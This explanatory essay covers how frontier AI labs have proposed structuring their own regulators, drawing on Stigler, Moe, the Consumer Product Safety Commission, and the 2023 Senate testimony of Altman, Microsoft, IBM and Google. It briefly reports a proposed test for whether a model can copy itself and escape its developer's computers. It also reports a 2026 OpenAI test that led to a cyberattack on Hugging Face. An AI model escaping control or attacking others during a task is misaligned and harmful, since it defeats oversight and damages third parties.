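# How frontier AI companies want their own regulators to be structured

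## Why regulated firms care how their regulator is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, known as labs, develop these models. The best-known Western labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The US federal body closest to their work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Since 2023 the labs have told legislators what sort of regulator they want, and their answers have ranged from an agency that issues licences to an evaluator with no power to stop a release. Much of what they propose concerns agency structure, which covers a regulator's powers, place in government, leadership, procedures, budget and exposure to the courts. Political scientists have argued since the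 1980s that these features often determine whom an agency serves.

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry obtains it from politicians in exchange for votes and money, and can gain direct subsidies, barriers against new entrants, restraints on substitute products (or help for complementary ones), and fixed prices. Producers usually prevail over consumers because a few firms each have a great deal at stake, while millions of consumers each lose a little and have little reason to find out about it. This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In Stigler's account the regulation serves the industry from the start, although the term "capture" suggests an agency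 that was honest at first.

Stigler's account works well for trades that lobbied for their own licensing boards, but less well for safety and pollution agencies, which many firms fought. Stigler also offered little explanation of how a group would want an agency organised once it knew that its opponents might later run the agency.

### Moe's argument

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, addressed that problem in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). The quotations below come from Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate-student notes on the essay.

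Moe starts with interest groups, because politicians mostly respond to what groups ask for. Suppose a group wins a law that creates an agency to serve it. The group cannot watch the staff closely and knows less than they do about the work, so it cannot write a rule for every case. It does best if the agency hires professionals, whose behaviour it can predict, and gives them reasonable autonomy. If the group had no other worry, it would ask for something close to the capable, flexible agency described in management textbooks.

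But the group will not always have allies in power. Its opponents may take control of the government and then redirect the agency or take it apart, a risk Moe calls political uncertainty. Discretion that helps the group now would help its opponents later, so the group gives some of it up. It asks for a detailed mandate and rigid procedures, few political appointees, a safe location in government, limits on political oversight, and a larger role for the courts. These are forms of insulation, or structural protection against later political control. The drawback, Moe writes, is that the winning groups end up with designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".

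Then they have to bargain with the losing side, which also has votes and wants the agency to fail. It asks for structures that let politicians influence the agency, appointments open to political direction, "objective" assessments of every decision's consequences, and procedures that allow it to present evidence, appeal and delay. Moe describes such opponents as "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". Presidents complicate the bargaining further because they want central control over agencies and tend to resist special interests, whereas legislators care more about particular favours for constituents than about overall policy.

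The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, was shaped by both pressures. Labour unions feared what later governments might do with it, so they added awkward mechanisms to force it to act. Business got a fragmented structure through compromise. Neither side would have designed the agency that resulted, which is why Moe concludes that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective".

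An agency's first design also tends to last. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), points out that American lawmaking offers many chances to block a bill, so protecting an agency from formal change usually takes a weaker coalition than creating it did. The losers cannot leave the arrangement the way they could opt out of a bad private contract. Moe also recounts Murray Horn's argument that legislators insulate an agency to make the benefits it provides last. Legislators cannot bind their successors, and interest groups give less in return for a benefit that the next legislature may cancel.

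How much insulation a group wants should depend on how likely it is to lose power. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* criticizes earlier work for ignoring that uncertainty about who will hold power varies, and uses a repeated game to derive conditions under which rivals can cooperate despite it. Parties that expect to take turns in office may have reason to leave each other's agencies alone.

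A regulated firm can have the motives of either side in Moe's bargain. If it opposes the agency, it has the losing group's reasons to cripple it. If it wants a regulator, or thinks one is coming anyway, it shares the winning group's fear of what a later government might do with the agency. A lab that volunteers for regulation can have both sets of motives at once.

### The features at stake

Moe explains why groups fight over structure. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) gives the most exact account of how structure changes decisions, in its "deck-stacking" argument. The argument starts from the weakness of punishing an agency after the fact. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President agree on a policy, and the agency carries out a different one. Any of the three can veto a correction, so none passes if even one of them prefers the agency's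 version to the original bargain. If all three dislike the agency's version, they will bargain from the new status quo and probably agree on something other than the original policy. A coalition that wants its bargain to survive therefore has to constrain the agency in advance.

When knowledge changes quickly, as it does with frontier models, legislators don't know exactly what to write into the statute, so they instead choose who will have influence over later decisions. McCubbins and colleagues expect the resulting agency's procedures to reproduce the political pressures present when the law passed, and to give an advantage to the affected groups that the enacting coalition favours. They also expect the agency's policy to shift as those groups' preferences shift, without a new law.

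The features that a firm can bargain over do different jobs:

- *Powers* settle what the agency can demand and who has to prove what. A drug maker must show that a drug is safe before selling it, while for chemicals, in the example that McCubbins and colleagues give, someone must show danger to keep the product off the market. Licensing and blocking authority, the legal power to stop, delay or reverse a release, belong here. A power can also lie idle. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency insisted before the Supreme Court that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases.
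- *Location* settles whose priorities surround the agency. A bureau inside a department answers to a cabinet secretary; an independent commission stands further from the White House.
- *Leadership* rules fix who appoints the heads, for how long, and on what grounds a president can dismiss them.
- *Procedures* determine whom the agency must hear and how much evidence it must assemble. They slow it down and make it announce its intentions, which gives affected groups time to alert their allies in Congress.
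- *Deadlines* can force an agency to act. They can also force it to let go, if a product goes ahead when the clock runs out.
- *Court review* sets how easily a challenger can overturn a decision. Under a lenient standard the agency need only avoid being arbitrary; under a stricter one it must show substantial evidence.
- *Funding* decides whether the agency can produce its own information or must depend on what firms supply. Money can also pay for poorly organised groups to take part.
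- *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, decides whether the federal agency is the only regulator. It raises the stakes on everything above, since a weak agency combined with broad preemption can leave less regulation than there was before.

The practical effect of each feature is less certain than the theory. Gersen and Berry (2016), in *Agency Design and Political Control*, found "virtually no empirical scholarship" linking design to agencies' behaviour, largely because structure seldom varies within one agency and most agencies' outputs are hard to compare. They avoided these problems by studying the distribution of federal money, a task many agencies share, and found that politicising senior posts affects how far agencies respond to politicians. The leadership rules therefore have some quantitative support, but the evidence for most of the other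 features comes from case studies.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

One of Moe's cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for the safety of household goods. It began with a national study commission. The Senate Commerce Committee heard that the study commission had counted, in its final report, 20 million injuries a year connected with consumer products, 110,000 permanent disabilities and 30,000 deaths. The study commission recommended an independent agency and, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission*, concluded in its report that industry self-regulation was failing to protect consumers.

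Congress followed the recommendation, and parts of its *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) are what Moe's winning group would want. Five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nobody who worked for a consumer product manufacturer or held substantial stock in one could serve. Senior staff had to wait a year before taking a job with a regulated manufacturer. The Commission sent its budget requests directly to Congress, without the usual filtering by the President's budget office.

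Business also had successes. Drug makers worked on the House version of the bill to keep the Food and Drug Administration out of the new agency, and the Act excluded drugs, food, tobacco and motor vehicles. The Commission could require advance notice of novel products but could not require licenses for them, and it had to go to court to seize an imminently dangerous product. Before releasing information that identified a manufacturer, it generally had to give the firm 30 days' notice and a chance to comment. A shorter version of that rule survived, and Adler (2021) called it "worse than a gag order" in *Section 6(b)*, which he wrote as the Commission's acting chairman.

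The oddest part of the design was the "offeror process", under which outsiders wrote the first draft of safety standards. The Commission had to publish a notice naming a product and its hazard, and inviting anyone to submit an existing standard or offer to develop a new one. Offers were due within 30 days. Unless it adopted an existing standard, the Commission had to accept at least one offer from a technically competent applicant likely to finish on time. Drafting normally ended 150 days after the notice. Until then, the Commission could not publish its own rule on the same risk, and it could work on one only if the offerors were not making satisfactory progress or the only offeror was a manufacturer, distributor or retailer of the product. Within 210 days of the notice, it had to propose a rule or withdraw the notice, and then had 60 more days to issue the rule or drop it. It could extend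 these periods for good cause. A final rule needed findings on the risk, the number of products affected, the cost to buyers and the disruption to trade, and a court could uphold the rule only if substantial evidence supported those findings.

The process was formally open to everyone, and offerors had to let consumer representatives take part and keep public records of dissenting views, but lack of money limited consumer groups' participation. Weingast (1978), who studied the Commission's first four years, describes how two groups competed to write a standard for swimming pool slides. The trade association estimated its costs at $451,500. A consumer organisation, working with a technical standards society, asked for $166,450, and the commissioners unanimously preferred its proposal. But the consumer side needed full reimbursement, and the Commission interpreted the Act as allowing only partial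 reimbursement. The Commission broke off talks and accepted the trade association's offer, and the association eventually took a contribution of $14,175. Consumers Union did write a standard for power lawn mowers, but doing so was a financial disaster for it.

A slightly earlier case shows how a trade association could use the power to draft standards. American bicycle makers wrote safety standards, unpaid, under a similar procedure at the Food and Drug Administration. They included design specifications meant to keep out foreign bicycles. The Commission inherited the draft and, as Weingast tells it, proposed it without knowing that it contained import restrictions. Organised cyclists, who are more devoted than the buyers of most products, noticed and protested, and the Commission sent the standards back for further study.

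An agency with more analysts might have noticed the trick. The Commission asked for average increases of 44 percent a year in its budget for analysing hazards and developing standards. Congress granted 1 percent, a smaller increase than for any other part of the agency's work. In its first four years the Commission completed two standards under the Act, for pool slides and for architectural glass.

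This evidence does not prove that business designed the agency for itself. Weingast says that both producers and consumer groups shaped the Act, and finds that the Commission responded to both. By July 1976 it had granted six of sixteen industry petitions for action and three of eleven from consumer groups, a somewhat higher rate for industry, though the numbers are small. The budget figures do not settle the question either. A theory in which industry designs the agency predicts little funding for analysis, because the agency must then rely on industry's information. But Weingast's preferred theory, in which every organised group gets a share, predicts the same for this agency. Disagreement among the affected groups could also explain the heavy procedure. McCubbins (1983) derived from a formal model that legislators impose more procedure whenever those groups disagree, and that they may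 give an agency wide discretion while also imposing many procedural requirements.

In the 1970s, manufacturers told the Senate that they wanted the Commission to rely on voluntary standards, in which they would play the main part. By about 2017, the law required the Commission to defer to such standards in most cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. Adler was still complaining in an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2023) that consumers took too little part in writing standards. Consumers still had the formal right to participate but no longer had the means to use it.

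### Four readings of a firm's proposal

Suppose, then, that a lab publishes a plan for its own regulator. The theories above suggest four ways to understand it.

A regulated firm may be trying to weaken the agency, like the losing group in Moe's account. Such a firm would want a regulator that can advise but cannot stop anything, carries the burden of proof, depends on a small annual budget and faces a legal challenge at each step. It would also be eager to see state laws preempted before any serious federal duty exists to replace them.

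The firm may be trying to use the agency against rivals. Stigler's work applies in this case, and the prediction partly reverses. The firm wants the agency to have real powers and enforce them firmly, as long as competitors find the rules harder to meet than it does. Licences, heavy fixed compliance costs and technical standards modelled on the firm's own practice would all help it. So would a low coverage threshold (the level of compute, revenue or spending above which a developer falls under the rules), because it would bring in smaller companies.

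A third possibility is that the lab wants to guard against future governments. It may accept a regulator today but fear that a later administration will use it to punish disfavoured companies, or abolish it and leave them subject to fifty state regimes. Moe's account of winning groups and Horn's account of durable bargains both suggest that such a lab would want fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, limits on their removal, professional staff, secure funding and grounds for action written into law.

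Finally, the lab may mean what it says about protecting the public. If so, it would propose rules that burden the lab itself: a regulator with the power to block the lab's own models, penalties for inadequate precautions even before any harm occurs, government testers who do not depend on the lab's data, and rights for outsiders to see the evidence and contest a decision.

| Feature | Weaken the agency | Use it against rivals | Guard against future governments | Protect the public |
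|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking authority | None | Yes, if rivals find approval harder to get | Only on grounds fixed in law | Yes, over the proposer's own models too |
| Coverage threshold | High, or full of exemptions | Low enough to catch smaller firms | No clear prediction | Follows the danger, whatever the firm's size |
| Leadership | Open to political direction | Open to industry insiders | Fixed terms, limits on removal | Independent of industry and of politicians |
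| Staff and funding | Small and easy to cut | Reliant on large firms' expertise | Secure from year to year | Enough for independent testing |
| Detailed statutory limits | Yes, on what the agency may do | Only where they burden rivals | Yes, on what it may do and must do | Few, alongside firm duties to act |
| Court review | Many chances to appeal and delay | No clear prediction | A check on political misuse | Open to the public as well as to firms |
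| Preemption | Broad, with little in its place | Broad, if federal rules favour large firms | Broad and hard to reverse | Only where federal rules are at least as strong |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. A request for real blocking authority is strong evidence against the first reading but is consistent with the other three. The coverage threshold is the best single clue to the second, because a firm that wants to burden small competitors gains little from a law that exempts them. Leadership distinguishes weakening from guarding, since Moe's losing group wants politicians to be able to influence the agency and the winning group wants them kept away. A firm that wants to weaken its regulator, or keep it dependent on the firm's own experts, probably wouldn't request an independent testing budget.

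An observer can learn very little from other features without knowing the details. Detailed statutory limits appear on both of Moe's lists, because winners want them for protection and losers want them to restrain the agency. Access to the courts also appears on both. A statute that only restricts when an agency may act, and leaves it free to do nothing, mostly weakens it. One that also requires the agency to test, publish or intervene under stated conditions constrains both a hostile president and a negligent one. The effect of a deadline similarly depends on what happens when the agency misses it. Preemption fits every column, so it means almost nothing until one knows what federal duty comes with it.

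These readings can all be true at once. A large lab could sincerely want dangerous models stopped, expect its smaller rivals to struggle with the paperwork, and worry about the next president. A published proposal is also a starting position in a negotiation, and a firm can safely endorse a strong agency that it expects Congress to reject. Its lobbying on pending bills, whose clauses may become law, is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its white papers.

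## A licensing agency: the 2023 proposals of OpenAI and Microsoft

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held its first hearing on rules for AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the labs, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

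Altman gave the senators one proposal on paper and another aloud. The spoken one describes a considerably stronger regulator.

### Altman's written and spoken proposals

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, with incentives to comply. Registration is usually much weaker than licensing, since a company that registers tells the government what it is doing but does not need its approval. The written testimony did not mention a new agency or any power to revoke a licence.

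At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission. He asked whether AI tools should need licences too, and whether an agency should issue them and be able to take them away. Altman agreed on each point. Later, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's answer, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is the fullest statement of what OpenAI was asking for.

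| Feature | Written testimony | Answer to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Form of permission | Licence or registration | Licence |
| Who administers it | Not specified | A new agency |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | The agency can take the licence away |
| Tests | Internal and external testing before release, with published results | Specific tests that a model must pass before release |
| Who writes the standards | A process involving many experts and organisations | Not specified |
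| Outside checks | Some form of external validation, to be worked out | Compulsory audits by experts outside both the company and the agency |

Under the written version, Congress could have let a developer register a model, test it, publish poor results and release it anyway. The spoken version ruled that out because it required a model to pass its tests before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

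Altman's answer suggests that OpenAI did not want a powerless regulator. But Graham had raised revocation first, and Kennedy had asked what Altman would wish for, not for his position on a bill, so the answer committed OpenAI to very little. The written testimony, which Altman had time to prepare, is probably a better guide to what the company was ready to defend in detail. In it, Altman did not explain who would pay for the "broad range of experts and organizations" to attend, a problem that had limited consumer groups' part in writing standards at the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

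### Which models would need a licence

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a licensing law would cover. Altman answered that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used to train a model, which the government would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model can influence people's behaviour or beliefs, or could help create novel biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

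The choice of threshold also affects when a regulator can apply it. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can measure most of its capabilities only afterwards. A capability threshold therefore works badly for licensing training, though it works for licensing release, and Altman wanted licences for both. A law that covered both would probably need a compute threshold to determine which projects to supervise and capability tests to decide whether the finished model could be released.

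Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. On that view, OpenAI was asking for licensing of its future products but not of GPT-4, which it had released two months earlier. The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with this, because a persuasion threshold might have covered GPT-4 immediately, depending on who set the test. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of models to manipulate and persuade was one of his "areas of greatest concern", with an election coming the next year.

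### How a licence works

Under most product law, a company may sell a product first, and a regulator or an injured customer has to show later that something is wrong with it. Licensing reverses this order by forbidding an activity to everyone until an agency decides that they qualify. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared licensing to a driving licence in testimony in September 2023, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He said a developer could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate".

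An ordinary enforcement agency that lacks staff leaves dangerous products on sale. Under licensing, products need approval before they can be sold, so a staff shortage delays safe products along with dangerous ones, unless the statute approves applications automatically after a deadline. Companies then have a reason to want the agency properly funded, and also a reason to press it to approve applications quickly.

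Marcus wanted AI developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug makers do. A developer would present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. Altman's version is less demanding, since the developer would only have to pass tests specified in advance. The difference is large because, as Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee, AI developers don't entirely understand how their technology works. An agency that required a full safety case might refuse nearly everyone, while one that accepted a list of passed tests might approve a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

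Because the agency could revoke a licence, the holder would remain under supervision after approval. Graham liked this as an incentive, because a careless company "could actually be taken out of business". The strength of the threat depends on what the licence covers, and the proponents differed on that. Altman spoke of licensing an "effort", Smith of licensing models and uses, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, of licensing companies. Revoking the licence for one model would remove a product, but revoking a company's licence to develop AI at all could close the company, and an agency would probably hesitate to do that except after a disaster.

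Revoking a license also works only while someone can still shut the model off. OpenAI sold access to its best models but kept their weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, on computers that it or Microsoft controlled, so an order to withdraw one could take effect the same day. No agency can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would have to regulate openly released models almost entirely through its decision before release.

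A licence also gives its holder some protection. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies act, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to withdraw the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action. An agency alarmed by a frontier model would presumably rely on the health and safety exception.

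### Microsoft's three layers

Nine days after the May hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which described where a licence would apply in more detail than Altman had. Microsoft divided the technology into applications, the models they run on, and the data centres that house the models. Courts and existing agencies would apply existing law to most applications. A new agency would license the most capable models and the operators of the data centres that ran them, and those operators would have to meet security requirements.

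The data-centre licence gives a regulator a second point of control. A developer that ignores the model rules still needs somewhere to run its models, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than software. Microsoft was proposing to regulate its own business, since it ran some of the world's largest data centres and supplied OpenAI's computing, but it could also expect to meet the requirements more easily than most companies.

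In September Smith asked for licences for advanced models and for certain high-risk applications, where even a fairly ordinary model can be dangerous. Smith wanted any AI that controlled systems such as the electricity grid, the water supply or a country's self-driving cars to have a safety brake, comparable to the circuit breaker in a house. Smith also wanted existing agencies to keep their roles rather than have one agency do everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve drugs and would need to learn to assess AI itself.

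Hirono had already pointed out that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator who looks only at the declared use will therefore miss much of what people do with it. Microsoft's design addresses this by regulating the model and the riskiest uses separately.

### The case for asking permission first

The senators and witnesses who favoured licensing repeatedly brought up social media. In 1996 Congress had passed Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, partly to give a young industry room to grow. Durbin was unhappy with the result and did not want to repeat it. A licence requires a decision before release, when it is still easy to change course. Graham added that an agency could be "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one.

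Hawley preferred lawsuits. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue the developer instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law barely covers harms such as mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion suit would change a company's behaviour well before any verdict. That is a good reply for harms that a court can trace to a company and the company can pay for. It is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a new pathogen, the kind of case Altman had in mind for the threshold, because no damages award would cover the loss.

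Licensing also offered an alternative to stopping work altogether. That spring, Marcus and thousands of others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman objected that nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. Altman thought the important question was whether a model met safety standards, and expected that labs would sometimes need to stop because they had found something they did not understand. A licence would make this a legal requirement, with development stopping when a model failed the standards and resuming when it passed, rather than after a fixed period.

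Then there was the small number of firms. Training a frontier model cost so much that few companies could do it, and Altman told Senator Cory Booker that having fewer developers to watch was one benefit of this. That is true, and it makes licensing more practical than it would be for, say, ordinary software. (It is also why critics suspect that licences would keep the number small.)

Blumenthal supported the idea but raised the most damaging objection to it. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless they have money and scientific expertise, the companies "will run circles around them". A burden of proof helps only if the agency's staff can tell good evidence from bad. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises, and that lawmakers who go straight to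 guardrails never ask whether a given system should exist. Altman's fixed list of tests is more vulnerable to box-checking than Marcus's safety case, because a developer can train a model to pass a known test.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction and that people could prevent serious harm by keeping a human between a model's output and anything dangerous. If he is right, rules for critical uses would be enough, and licensing the model itself would add little. The argument for licensing models depends on whether some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, arise wherever the model is available.

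### An international agency

Durbin pointed out that even an excellent US agency would have no power over models built abroad. Altman cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. He said the United States should act first and could then use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to bring other countries into a common system. When Graham pressed him about China, Altman allowed that this need not be a world organisation, as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect.

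OpenAI set out a fuller proposal on 22 May, which the law firm Pillsbury summarised soon afterwards. An international authority would oversee systems above a high threshold, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It would inspect these systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit deployment, and set security requirements. It would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

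That is more power than the nuclear agency has. The agency does not license reactors and cannot close them. Its inspectors report what they find, and if a government breaks the rules, other governments and the UN Security Council decide what to do. Governments would have to give an AI authority powers they have withheld from the nuclear agency for more than sixty years. OpenAI would limit the authority to existential risk, which makes this somewhat more plausible because governments would give up less.

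Altman's plan also depends on lasting American leverage over AI chips. Nvidia's Dally told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, and that developers abroad had workable alternatives to American hardware. Nvidia had a motive to play down American leverage, since it sold most of the chips in question and stood to lose sales if governments restricted them. But the plan does weaken as soon as a country outside the system can make competitive chips of its own.

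### What the proposals left open

A bill creating such an agency would have to specify who runs it, who can dismiss them, who funds it and how a refused applicant can appeal. OpenAI and Microsoft said very little about any of this in their testimony. Smith wanted the agency to be independent. Altman did not say where in government it should sit. Marcus suggested a Cabinet-level organisation, whose head a president could dismiss at will, while Senator Peter Welch wanted an independent commission like the one that regulates Wall Street. Altman came closest to discussing leadership when Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to send the senator recommendations for other people. Letting a lab help choose its own regulators would create a clear risk of regulatory capture, but an offer made in a half-joking exchange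 is weak evidence that OpenAI intended this.

OpenAI did not ask for fixed terms or limits on removal, although Moe's theory suggests that a lab worried about future governments would. It may have been too early for such details. The labs may also have seen little political risk, because in 2023 Republicans and Democrats on the subcommittee seemed to want much the same thing. Blumenthal called the effort "very deeply and broadly bipartisan".

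Blumenthal and Hawley published their own framework a few days before the September hearing. They proposed an independent oversight body with expertise in AI, which would license companies doing high-risk development and work with other agencies to enforce the law. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators named GPT-4 as an example of a model sophisticated enough for the rules to cover its developer, whereas Altman had placed the threshold above GPT-4.

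The framework also addressed regulatory capture, which had worried Hawley in May. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the agency's staff. People harmed by AI could sue, and Blumenthal wanted state attorneys general to have a role in enforcement, so a timid or captured agency could not shield a company from other enforcers. Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step in the right direction", publicly supporting a design that included more ways to punish Microsoft than the company's own proposal did.

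The senators said almost as little as the companies about the remaining questions. They did not specify how many leaders the agency would have, how long they would serve or on what grounds they could be removed. Without such rules, an agency's independence depends on the president's restraint. They gave no budget or source of funds, despite Blumenthal's warning in May. They also set no deadline for deciding applications and no special route of appeal, so a developer refused a license would have had to rely on the ordinary courts and general administrative law. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress passed no licensing law. In May 2025 Altman and Smith appeared before another Senate committee and urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

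## Existing agencies, technical standards and voluntary commitments

In 2023, IBM and Google argued against a licensing agency and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in the settings where people use it. Google also wanted a central body to advise those agencies on technical standards. Most of what the US government and the labs have set up since then is closer to these plans than to a licensing system.

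### The case against a new agency

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman in May 2023 and asked Congress for what IBM called "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the underlying technology. She argued that a system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job should face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants, because it affects society much more. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and, for high-risk uses, test for bias and other harms and attest that they had done so. When Senator Graham asked whether this required an agency, Montgomery said the government should build on what it already had.

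A month later Google answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that advises the president on telecommunications policy. Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, with a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical guidance, as the hub. The spokes would be the agencies that already oversee banks, hospitals and other regulated industries. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI", arguing that such a department's general rules would fit badly with the many settings in which people use the technology.

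Much of the necessary law already exists. In April 2023, four federal agencies covering consumer protection, consumer finance, civil rights and job discrimination announced that their powers applied to automated systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Existing agencies also have expertise in the fields they regulate. Whether a diagnostic system makes too many errors depends on what doctors do with its output and how well they manage without it, and the Food and Drug Administration employs people who can judge that. An AI agency would have to hire its own experts or keep consulting those at existing agencies.

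Moe's point that an agency's first design tends to last is another argument against a single licensing agency. Legislators in 2023 knew little about what frontier models could do three years later, so an agency founded then might have kept the wrong thresholds and tests for decades. Spreading the work across several agencies also limits the damage from capture, since an industry that controls one regulator still has to face the others. And a president who wanted to punish a lab could do so more easily through a single licensing office.

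The plan is weakest against dangers that are not tied to a particular use, such as help with a pathogen, because no sector regulator is responsible for them. Some harms also happen before a model has any customers. In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Senator Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Prosecutors and courts can act after such an event, but under IBM's or Google's plan no agency would have been responsible for checking the test beforehand.

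Both plans also suited the companies that proposed them. Neither plan would have let an agency stop the release of a Google model. IBM sold AI mostly to other businesses and was not competing to build the largest models. But its proposed rules would have applied to its own customers, so it was not simply trying to shift the burden onto rivals.

### How a committee writes a standard

NIST usually writes its own guidance after consulting the public. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary set of steps for identifying, measuring and managing risks. A consensus standard, by contrast, is a technical rule that a committee of interested parties has agreed on.

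In the United States, the American National Standards Institute, a private body, accredits the organisations that run standards committees. Its rules sort committee members by interest, typically into producers, users and a general category. On a committee that writes safety standards, no category may hold more than a third of the seats. The committee must consider objections and allow appeals. Consensus requires only substantial agreement, so a small minority cannot block a draft indefinitely.

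At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a national standards body proposes a topic, experts prepare a working draft, and the committee revises it in response to comments. Countries then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process often takes about three years, which is longer than most frontier models remain among the most capable.

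Employers generally pay the salaries and travel of the experts they send to standards committees, and standards organisations get their income largely from membership fees and sales of the finished documents. A large lab can afford to send staff to every meeting, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. Consumer groups had the same difficulty at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Frontier labs also hold much of the knowledge about how to test their models, so a committee may still depend on a lab's first draft even if its votes are evenly balanced.

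Voting rules can also fail to stop companies from blocking a competitor's product. In 1980 a maker of plastic electrical conduit wanted the National Fire Protection Association to allow its product in the national electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. A specialist panel approved the proposal. Steel conduit producers then recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the annual meeting, where it lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust liability. The plastic conduit maker won damages, but only after years of litigation.

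### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

An agency can incorporate a standard into a regulation by citing it. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Normally only the cited edition is binding. If a standards organisation improves the standard the next year, the old text remains law until the agency changes its rule. This is a serious drawback for frontier AI. These organisations also hold copyright in their standards and sell them, so people have sometimes had to pay to read rules that bind them. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a non-profit group to post incorporated standards online for free.

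The government can also use its purchasing to require a standard. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information have to buy products validated against a NIST standard, and suppliers often sell the same products to other customers. Procurement needs no new regulator, but it doesn't constrain a lab that is willing to lose government business, and a later administration can easily change the terms.

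A third method is a safe harbour, a legal protection for firms that follow a given standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, gets a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. A firm can ignore the framework, but it would face those lawsuits without the defence. The incentive works only if the lawsuits are a real threat.

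The European Union uses something similar for general-purpose models. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary AI code of practice can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is legally binding. A developer that refuses to sign has to show compliance in some other way.

Even when no statute mentions a standard, courts may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do, though they need not accept that following it was enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs had none, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A lab that follows an industry standard therefore has some protection in court, but it could still be held liable if the standard itself is careless.

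### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

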